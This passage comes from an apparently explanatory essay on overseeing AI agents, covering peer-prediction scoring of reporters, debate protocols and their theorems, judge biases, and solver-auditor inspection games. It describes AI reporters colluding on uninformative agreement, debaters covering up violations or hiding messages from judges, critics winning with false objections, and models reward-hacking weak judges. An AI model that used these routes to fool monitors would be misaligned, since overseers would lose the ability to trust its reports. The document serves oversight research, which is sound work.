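Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy is to ask graders for their cheap judgements too, and to reward the expensive judgement only for what it reveals beyond them. An overseer of AI reporters already has the cheap signal, because it wrote the instructions. It can show them to the expert for both predictions, so that the source earns

log P(target's report | source's report, instructions) − log P(target's report | instructions).

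The table gives a reporter's average score in the example with eight files. It assumes that reporters who describe the record make no mistakes and that the expert has learned how each reporter behaves.

| This reporter | The other reporter | Expert doesn't see the instructions | Expert sees the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the record | Describes the record | 3 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Repeats the instructions | Describes the record | 2.57 bits | 0 |
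| Describes the record | Repeats the instructions | 2.57 bits | 0 |
| Repeats the instructions | Repeats the instructions | 3 bits | 0 |

Reporters that repeat the instructions now earn nothing, because the expert already knows them. Two accurate reporters earn only about 0.07 bits when the agent complied, since the expert expected that, but about 7.1 bits when it edited a wrong file. More than four-fifths of their average reward therefore comes from wrong-file edits, the episodes the developer most needs to know about. Reporters that misread 10% of records earn only about 0.12 bits, but that is still more than they would earn by repeating the instructions.

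The last two rows show a remaining problem. If the other reporter only repeats the instructions, no report can earn more than 0. Repetition is still an equilibrium, although no longer a rewarding one, and if reading the record takes effort, a reporter does better by not reading it. Training that starts with reporters that all repeat would give none of them an incentive to change. Developers should therefore start with reporters that already describe records fairly well, or use audits to score some reports. Gao and colleagues proved that, for the peer mechanisms they examined, adding peer scores does not reduce the number of audits needed.

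The reward also shrinks when violations are rare. If the agent edits the wrong file in one episode out of a thousand, perfectly accurate reports earn about 0.014 bits each. Even a small penalty for reading would then outweigh the reward.

Asking only whether the agent complied has a similar effect to showing the expert the instructions. A repeating reporter then always sends "complied" and earns 0. Two accurate reporters earn about 0.29 bits. The other 0.14 bits in the table came from naming which wrong file the agent edited.

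Qiu and colleagues include the question in the expert's prompt. The prompt contains three earlier questions with the answers of both source and target, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The baseline prompt keeps all the questions but leaves out the source's answers. The published formula doesn't include the question, so a developer who followed only the formula might leave it out. A developer who followed the prompts and put the instructions in place of the question would get the scores in the right-hand column, at least with a good enough expert.

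A weak expert may still reward repetition. Suppose both reporters repeat the instructions, and the expert has read them but gives the target's exact wording a probability of only 50%. After seeing the same wording in the source's report, it raises this to 95%. Repetition then earns log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits, more than twice what flawless description should earn. Qiu and colleagues found that weaker experts often resist deception better, but removing the reward for repetition requires an expert that can make full use of the instructions. Their experiments did not include participants that merely restated the question, so they don't show how small an expert can safely be. Developers can test an expert with little effort by scoring a program that copies out the instructions, which should earn close to 0.

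### Evidence from peer review

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline of this kind on reviews of scientific papers in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. Their score is the log probability that a language model gives to one review after reading another. In a second version, the model also reads the paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by restating it. They prove that careful and truthful reviewing is an approximate equilibrium if the language model's predictions are accurate enough. The advantage over lazy reviewing is at least the information that careful reviews share and that is missing from the abstract and the lazy review, minus an allowance for the model's errors.

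They sampled reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. In 500 comparisons, they replaced one human review with a review by GPT-4 and measured how much the score fell. The average fall was 2.9 without the abstract (standard deviation 20.5) and 5.4 with it (standard deviation 14.7). The changes roughly followed a bell curve, so these figures imply that the human review scored higher about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. The abstract helped, but a single score is still weak evidence about a single review. That matters less in training, where errors average out over thousands of reports, than when deciding whether to trust one report.

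Lu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each review in a standard format before scoring. Otherwise, a reviewer could earn reward for matching another's style or summary of the paper. Reporters trained from the same base model probably share many habits of wording, so a standard format would be useful for them too. Lu and colleagues did not test reviewers who deliberately try to exploit the score.

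### Other things reporters can agree on

Showing the expert the instructions removes only one way for the reporters to agree without reading the record carefully. Both reporters can also see how many entries the record has. If they used that number to choose one of the eight file names, with each name equally likely, their reports would always match and the expert couldn't predict them from the instructions. Each reporter would score 3 bits, seven times as much as for a flawless description. Separately trained reporters may never learn the same rule for choosing names. The risk is probably greater if all the reporters are copies of one model and developers update them together, because every copy then learns the same rule.

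The overseer can add the record's length to the baseline, along with other signals it thinks of, such as the agent's closing summary. But it can't add the whole record, because an expert able to read it would predict an accurate report without help from the source, and accurate reporters would receive no reward.

Reporters can also agree because they share a blind spot. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so someone who knows that the answer is Maine may do better by saying Florida. Suppose one reporter detects the template trick and the others don't. The expert initially assigns "complied" a probability of 95%, then lowers it to 10% after reading this reporter's "did not comply". The others send "complied", so the reporter that was right loses about 3.2 bits.

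A longer report can reduce this loss. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If the reporter explains that the script rebuilds the test file and that a reader could easily miss this, a capable expert may still predict that the other reporters will say "complied". The reporter then avoids the penalty, but it scores no higher than a reporter that missed the trick and also led the expert to predict "complied".

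### When the designer knows what reporters believe

Bergemann and colleagues show what peer scoring can achieve when the designer knows how each agent's private information affects its beliefs about the other agents. Their example has two agents, two equally likely states and two types of private information. To apply it to reporting, suppose the coding agent complies in half of all episodes, and in those episodes neither reporter sees a sign of a violation. In the other half, exactly one reporter sees a sign, and each reporter is equally likely to see it.

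A reporter that sees a sign can be certain that the other saw nothing. A reporter that sees nothing should give a probability of 2/3 that the other also saw nothing, and 1/3 that it saw a sign. The designer knows this, so it can convert each report into a prediction about the other report and score it as

2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

| | Other reports nothing | Other reports a sign |
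|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports a sign | 1 | −1 |

If the other reporter is truthful, a reporter that saw nothing scores on average (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 for saying so, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for claiming to have seen a sign. A reporter that saw a sign scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. In both cases, telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9.

In the original example, the agents also choose actions and have their own preferences about them. The designer has to know those preferences to cancel them with a payment, and it sets an infinite penalty for any action other than the one it wants. In the general version, it also multiplies the peer score by a constant large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable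 of, provided that agents with different private information also have different beliefs about the others. That last condition can easily fail for reporters. A reporter that found the template trick and one that found nothing may both be sure that the others will send "complied", and this kind of score can't separate them.

The designer's knowledge also has to be accurate. Suppose the agent complies in 95% of episodes, but the designer still uses the table above. A reporter that saw nothing now believes there is about a 97% chance that the other saw nothing too. It earns 0.76 on average for telling the truth and 0.95 for falsely claiming to have seen a sign. Truth stops being the best choice under this table once the compliance rate exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Recalculating the table for 95% makes truth the best choice again, but telling the truth then raises the expected score by only 0.0013,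 169 times less than before.

In Qiu and colleagues' method, an expert supplies the probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know these beliefs. The method is therefore vulnerable to errors in the expert's predictions instead of errors in the designer's table.

Even a correct table can allow empty reports. Suppose one reporter always reports nothing and the other always reports a sign, whatever is in the record. Under the table above, they score 1/9 and 1, respectively. The first reporter's score would fall to −1 if it switched to reporting a sign, and the second's would fall to 7/9 if it switched to reporting nothing. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a degenerate reporting equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

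## Rewarding a second AI for contesting the report

Reporters scored by comparison with each other can earn reward by agreeing on something worthless. *Debate* does not reward agreement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer the same question, take turns making short statements, and let a human judge pick the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such games "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

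The reporter and a second AI, the *challenger*, both read the coding agent's action record and separately answer whether the agent followed the instruction not to edit the test file. If they agree, both earn 0 and the judge does not open the record. If they disagree, the side that claims a violation has to name an entry in the record, and the judge reads only that entry. The side that was right earns 1 and the other loses 1.

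The table gives the average rewards per episode if the agent complies 95% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes.

| | Challenger reads the record | Challenger repeats the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter reads the record | Reporter 0, challenger 0 | Reporter 0.05, challenger −0.05 |
| Reporter repeats the instructions | Reporter −0.05, challenger 0.05 | Reporter 0, challenger 0 |

If both reporters repeat the instructions, either one can gain 0.05 by reading instead, because it then wins the five episodes in 100 that contain a violation. Reading adds 0.05 whatever the other reporter does, so repeating is no longer an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in the table is for both to read. If the effort of reading lowers a reporter's payoff by more than 0.05, the reporters will go back to repeating, but the overseer can prevent this by raising the stake. Raising it from 1 to 10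 increases the gain from reading to 0.5.

The challenger should answer before it sees the report. Suppose instead that it sees the report first and can accept it without reading anything else, and that reading reduces each side's reward by 0.01. If the reporter were always truthful, the challenger would stop reading, and the reporter would then have no reason to read either. In equilibrium, the reporter repeats the instructions in about 19% of episodes, the challenger checks 20% of the "complied" reports, and about 15% of violations go unreported.

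Debate may also expose the template trick. If the challenger names the entry where the agent ran the script, the reporter may reply that the script only tidies templates. The challenger can then point to the line that rebuilds the test file, and the judge needs to check only that line.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let *t* be the probability that the judge accepts a true accusation, and *f* the probability that it accepts a false one. On average, the challenger earns 2*t* − 1 for a true accusation and 2*f* − 1 for a false one. Debate works as intended only if *t* is above one half and *f* is below one half.

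A judge that favours the reporter can make *t* too low. If the judge accepts only 40% of true accusations, the challenger loses 0.2 on average for each violation it points out, so it does better by staying silent. Two repeating reporters are then in equilibrium again.

A judge that accepts too many false accusations rewards the challenger for inventing faults. If it accepts 60% of them, the challenger earns an average of 0.2 for each one. In 100 episodes, it could earn an average of 19 from accusations in the 95 compliant ones, while the five real violations are worth at most 5. The overseer can raise the penalty for a failed accusation, say from 1 to 3, so that the challenger gains from accusing only when its chance of winning is above 75%. But this also discourages true accusations that the judge would probably reject.

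Skilful wording can sway a judge toward a right or a wrong answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories that they had not read and whose culprits were known to the researchers. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

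A shift of that size matters most near the threshold. If the judge already accepted 45% of invented faults, the shift would let the second AI gain reward on average by inventing them, but not if the judge accepted 20%. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to manipulation already selected for its effect. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect alone. A judge who can open the disputed entry may also be harder to sway than one who has only the speeches.

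### Debaters with a common interest

The payoffs above leave the two systems nothing to gain by cooperating. That changes if both also earn a reward *v* whenever the overseer accepts the agent's work. When both cover up a violation, each earns *v*, but if only one system exposes it, that system earns 1. With *v* = 0.5, exposing the violation still earns more in a single episode.

Over many episodes, two systems that remember past episodes could cover up for each other and earn 0.5 each time, whereas both earn 0 once they both report violations. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play, but their argument requires a zero-sum game, and the shared reward makes this game non-zero-sum. The overseer should therefore keep acceptance out of both rewards, and it can erase the systems' memory between episodes.

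Even in a zero-sum debate, the systems may have aims that the reward doesn't cover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that wins with acceptable statements but chooses among them to convey information about something else. In the paper's model, the debater states many probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors in each. The debater can reveal a hidden fact by shifting every probability slightly, without hurting its chance of winning, and the amount of information it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist across rounds narrows this channel but doesn't close it. Two debaters could conceivably use such a channel to coordinate, but the paper studies what reaches the judge, not collusion.

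### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues considered a judge that works in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge advised by one AI can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. If two AIs debate optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

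Rewarding a second AI for contesting the report helps with the hard version of informed oversight, where there is no short proof that the first AI complied. If a capable challenger would earn reward for naming a log entry that touched the test file, and it names none, that is evidence that none did.

Debate can also settle claims about totals. Suppose the reporter claims that 12 of 512 entries touch the test file, seven in the first half of the record and five in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the challenger picks one that is wrong. The reporter then splits that half in the same way. After nine splits, the dispute is about a single entry. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers.

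Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies its rule without error. They call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. In the accompanying article, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving say they cannot guarantee that training will lead to optimal play, and warn that people may be too biased to judge even the simplest disputed facts.

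If a debate is designed for debaters with unlimited computing power, the honest one might be able to win only by an impossibly long search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this problem for tasks that a person could check step by step. One debater writes out every step, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs work proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than doing the task. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

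The guarantee is weaker when people's judgements vary, and it holds only if small changes in individual judgements have a limited effect on the final answer. Let *K* be the largest ratio between a change in the probability of the final answer and the change in the probability of a judgement that caused it. *K* is small for the average of many opinions, but large for whether the number of "yes" votes is odd or even, because a single vote can change that. The protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time.

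A constant number can still be large. With the numbers in their published protocol, settling one disputed step at *K* = 1 takes about 20 million samples of human judgement, although proofs of this kind often use far larger numbers than are needed in practice. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

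Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, that the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation built from *s* simple logical operations. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Most of these bits give the location of the alleged error, and the rest are the values the judge checks there. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it gives no bound on how much computation they need.

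### Errors that neither side can find

A challenger sometimes knows that a claim is false but can't find the error in the argument for it. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which to dispute. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

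Reports could contain the same kind of argument. A reporter might claim that 300 edits to a login system leave it as secure as before, and defend each edit separately. The challenger may have good reason to doubt the overall claim but be unable to name the edit that causes the weakness.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the challenger's task. The *prover* still splits its claim into smaller ones. The challenger, called the *estimator*, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the prover's reward depends on how large the estimator's error is.

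The prover gains little from an error that it can't find itself. Suppose it makes ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error again when it splits that claim, the next estimate is off by about 0.01.

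In the main theorem, an estimator can hold a dishonest prover to very little reward on average, using a limited amount of extra computation. An honest prover can earn a positive reward if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is *stable*. A number *ρ* measures stability. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being changed, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. For example, a claim that most studies support a drug has *ρ* = 4 if two-thirds of them do. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

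The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of times the argument splits. This guarantee is weak for claims of compliance, because one bad entry makes them false. Splitting "none of these 512 entries breaks the instruction" in half nine times gives *ρ* = 2 and a guaranteed reward of 1/1,024, which would be hard to detect in noisy training. Using fewer splits with more claims in each could require far more computation, since the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims per split. The method suits arguments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, such as a large set of tests.

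### Judges who lack information

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, or with a judge who gets no help. Results depend a good deal on whether the judge lacks information or skill.

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment, in which the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, just as a reporter can't fake an entry that a program looks up in the record.

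In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested language models on questions about long texts that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges more than consultancy did, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the debaters finding the right passage, which would still save a developer a lot of reading.

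### Judges who lack skill

A compliance officer who can't follow database queries gains less from having somebody find the right entry. Kenton and colleagues studied this kind of gap in ability in 2024 by having weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate did only a little better than consultancy, and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

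Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate does help. A strong model solved a programming or visual logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic also stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also looked at how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

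| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
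| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test whether both conditions hold before using a challenger.

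Further rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough to check a report, and it takes less computation than a full debate. In the programming test where debate had helped, adding a second model to defend an answer still did worse than debate. The benefit therefore seems to come from criticism and not just from more computation.

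Other recent comparisons are mixed. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports that judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with consultancy on questions that combine text and images. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. With one pair of models, this format beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow. But rewarding two systems for agreeing on a report would bring back the incentive to repeat the instructions.

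*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges more clearly than AI judges. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Combining several people's judgements by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

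With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most other AI judges showed no gain comparable to GPT-5.2's. A company that replaces its human judge with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will work as well. The human figure of 57.6% is itself far too low to settle individual cases.

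### Training with debate

A method that helps a judge may stop helping after a model has trained against that judge for a long time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not win.

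Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The sustained accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

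In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave out detail that the judge needs. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues also found that the critic learned to win with false objections, even as the solutions became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues believe that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

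A challenger for the coding agent could be easier to control, because each accusation has to name an entry. This helps most when one entry is enough to settle the accusation. With an instruction such as "stay within what the customer asked for", the dispute will often be about what the customer meant, so the challenger can more easily invent a fault.

### Adversaries that produce hard cases

An adversary can also improve reports without debating. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model learns to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games reward clear reasoning more directly than true conclusions. Applied to reports, such a game would reward evidence that a weak checker can follow, like a short chain of entries from the script to the test file.

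Developers can also train an adversary to produce cases that a monitor gets wrong, then train the monitor on them. Unlike planted violations that people design in advance, these cases become harder as the monitor improves. Beigi and colleagues describe such a scheme in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). A "Hacker" looks for answers that earn undeserved reward from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. An "Auditor" learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activity.

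Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so labelling all of them as cheating would teach the Auditor to flag good work. The scheme gives an answer a high suspicion score only if it outscores the answer people preferred and gains its reward in a way that doesn't fit those preferences. An adversary for a reporter would need similar care. If it were rewarded whenever the reporter sent "complied", it could earn that reward by producing harmless records, and the reporter would learn to raise false alarms.

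### Testing with a deliberately flawed overseer

A challenger can make up for some weaknesses in an overseer but not others. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue. The clue's true score is the number of good words the program guesses before it picks a bad one.

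The overseer is a program that estimates this score and rewards the clue-giver accordingly. A "negligent" overseer ignores two of the bad words. A "biased" one considers every word but treats two of the bad ones as only half as similar to the clue as they are. In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the clue-giver for fooling the overseer, to see how much damage a model could do if it looked for the overseer's flaw.

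Without a critic, the negligent overseer estimated that clues scored 4.22 on average, but their true average was 2.78. When the clue-giver also earned reward for fooling the overseer, the estimate stayed high, at 4.00, while the true score fell to 1.73. With a flawless overseer, clues scored 3.29.

The researchers then trained a critic to name bad words that the guesser would pick too early. The overseer no longer had to search for bad words itself and only checked the comparisons that the critic named, so negligence made no difference. Clues scored 2.95 on average, or 2.87 when the clue-giver had a reason to cheat, and 91% of the overseer's verdicts were correct. The overseer also made only about a quarter as many comparisons per clue as a flawless overseer working without help.

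The critic did not correct the bias. When it named a bad word that the overseer underrated, the overseer still got the comparison wrong. Only 72% of the overseer's verdicts were correct, and 65% when the clue-giver had a reason to cheat. In the coding example, a challenger can help a developer who never opened the script much more than it can help one who reads the line that rebuilds the test file and decides that this doesn't count as editing it.

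A critic in the game can't win by exaggerating because, as a reader commented, the most damaging objection to a clue is always the bad word that determines its true score. Exaggeration could help a challenger win an argument about whether an agent exceeded a customer's request, so the game was an easier setting for a critic.

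## Training the actor and the reporter together

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the actor breaks its instructions at a fixed rate. When developers train the actor and the reporter together, each adapts to the other, and that rate changes. Once the actor becomes reliable, the reporter can stop looking for violations, which can lead the actor to start breaking its instructions again.

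### The solver-auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a small game. The *solver* (the actor) either complies or commits a violation, and the *auditor* (the reporter) decides whether to call for an audit. Five numbers describe the rewards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Reporter's reward when its audit finds a violation | 1 |
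| *f* | Reporter's penalty when its audit finds compliance | 0.5 |
| *k* | Reporter's cost for any audit | 0.1 |
| *g* | Actor's gain from a violation | 0.4 |
| *D* | Actor's loss when an audit finds a violation | 2 |

Let *q* again be the probability that the actor complies, and *r* the probability that the reporter calls for an audit. A violation brings the actor *g* but costs it *D* with probability *r*. Compliance therefore earns the actor more by

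*rD* − *g*.

An audit finds a violation with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it earns the reporter

(1 − *q*)*c* − *qf* − *k* = *c* − *k* − *q*(*c* + *f*).

With the example numbers, auditing raises the reporter's expected reward only while the actor complies in fewer than 60% of episodes. If the actor complies in 95%, each audit lowers the reporter's reward by 0.525 on average, so training makes audits rarer. Once the reporter audits fewer than 20% of episodes, the actor gets more reward on average from violating than from complying, and training makes it less reliable.

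Neither side is under pressure to change only when both expressions are zero. This gives the equilibrium

*q* = (*c* − *k*)/(*c* + *f*) = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and *r* = *g*/*D* = 0.4/2 = 0.2.

The actor breaks its instructions in 40% of episodes, and 32% of all episodes contain a violation that nobody audits.

A developer might try to improve this result by doubling the actor's penalty, *D*, to 4. The reporter then audits 10% of the time, half as often as before, and compliance stays at 60%. The share of episodes with an unaudited violation rises slightly, to 36%.

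The reporter's rewards determine compliance. Removing the penalty *f* raises compliance from 60% to 90%. If *f* is kept, raising the catch reward to 11.5 gives 95% compliance, and raising it to 59.5 gives 99%.

The calculation changes if an actor that tries to comply sometimes fails, a case Agarwal and colleagues treat in an appendix. Suppose it fails 5% of the time and audits are accurate. With a catch reward above 11.5, those failures alone make auditing worthwhile for the reporter, so in equilibrium the actor always tries to comply and the reporter always audits. That is good for compliance, but the overseer has to provide the resources to audit every episode.

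In the basic game, the reporter also chooses its audits blindly, whereas a real reporter can read the record and pick suspicious episodes. Agarwal and colleagues propose a version for practical use in which a judge examines every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The overseer fixes that share, so it doesn't shrink when the actor looks reliable. They don't solve for the equilibrium of this version.

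### Inspection games

Economists have long studied such conflicts as *inspection games*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among their applications. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that these games have no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice, because whatever the outcome, one side would want to switch.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) starts from a simple version of the game in which inspecting an innocent person carries no extra cost. The equilibrium crime rate is then the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal, and does not depend on the penalty for crime. The solver-auditor game gives the same formula when *f* is zero.

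The political scientist George Tsebelis used the inspection game to illustrate the common mistake of treating the chance of getting caught as fixed. A developer makes this mistake by measuring how often a reporter catches violations, then raising the actor's penalty and assuming that the catch rate will stay the same. According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments with people found that higher punishments reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deter offenders more than the equilibrium implies.

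Learning may never reach the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the two choices in each group. Crime is then more likely to die out when penalties are either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime than when they are in between.

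Their most worrying case has very few inspectors for many citizens. If crime starts out too rare for inspection to be worthwhile, all the inspectors soon stop. Since they learn only by copying each other, none can start again, and crime becomes widespread. A company with one reporter for many agents has a similar ratio, but language models don't learn by copying peers, and random sampling during training still produces a few audits. But a reporter that audits one episode in 10,000 will rarely find a violation that would reinforce auditing, so the actor could misbehave for a long time before the reporter recovered.

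### Rewards that change during training

Because fixed rewards lead to cycles or to a poor equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues suggest changing the rewards during training. The overseer first assigns each outcome a value that stays the same throughout training. In their coding experiment, a correct solution that the auditor does not flag is worth 1, a wrong solution that it catches is worth 0.5, no attempt is worth 0.1, a false alarm is worth −0.3, and a wrong solution that it misses is worth −1. A controller then repeatedly picks a set of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, and measures the resulting value on separate problems.

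The solver and the auditor were both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters. The solver wrote a Python program for a given problem or declined to answer. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either declined or wrote one test that should fail if the program had a bug. The controller chose from eight sets of rewards, one of which raised the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and cut its penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 0.55.

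The controller was a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options whose results are uncertain. It kept an estimate of how well each set of rewards worked, giving recent results more weight. It then added random noise to each estimate, with more noise for sets it had rarely tried, and picked the set with the highest total. Over 80 rounds, the share of samples that were wrong attempted solutions fell from 0.619 to 0.286.

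| Training method | Wrong attempts at the end, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Switching among eight sets of rewards | 0.286 |
| Default rewards throughout | 0.598 |
| Rewards of only 0 or 1 throughout | 0.608 |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 0.622 |

Under the default rewards, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time when the researchers checked partway through training. They think this happened because, as the game predicts, the auditor has too little reason to look for mistakes once the solver improves. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because about 60% of samples were still wrong attempts at the end of training.

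The auditor may instead have been bad at writing tests. The default rewards included a penalty of 2 for malformed output. Suppose 60% of the programs were wrong, and every well-formed test caught any bug without causing false alarms. Declining would still earn more if over 22% of the auditor's outputs were malformed. A developer who sees that a reporter has stopped reporting violations should therefore check whether violations have become rare or the reporter can't describe them in the required form.

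It is also unclear why switching helped. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates for them were nearly equal, so its choices were close to random. The main comparisons did not include random switching. They also used only one training run per method, so luck could explain part of the difference.

Some of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. A solver can do very well on this measure by declining most problems. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining, its wrong attempts fell to 1.0% of samples because it declined 97.5% of the problems. The solver trained with switching rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it was wrong on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

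The trade-off was less favourable on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. Wrong attempts made up 56.75% of samples, compared with 84% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that pair's solver, and the overall value was lower than for the original, untrained model.

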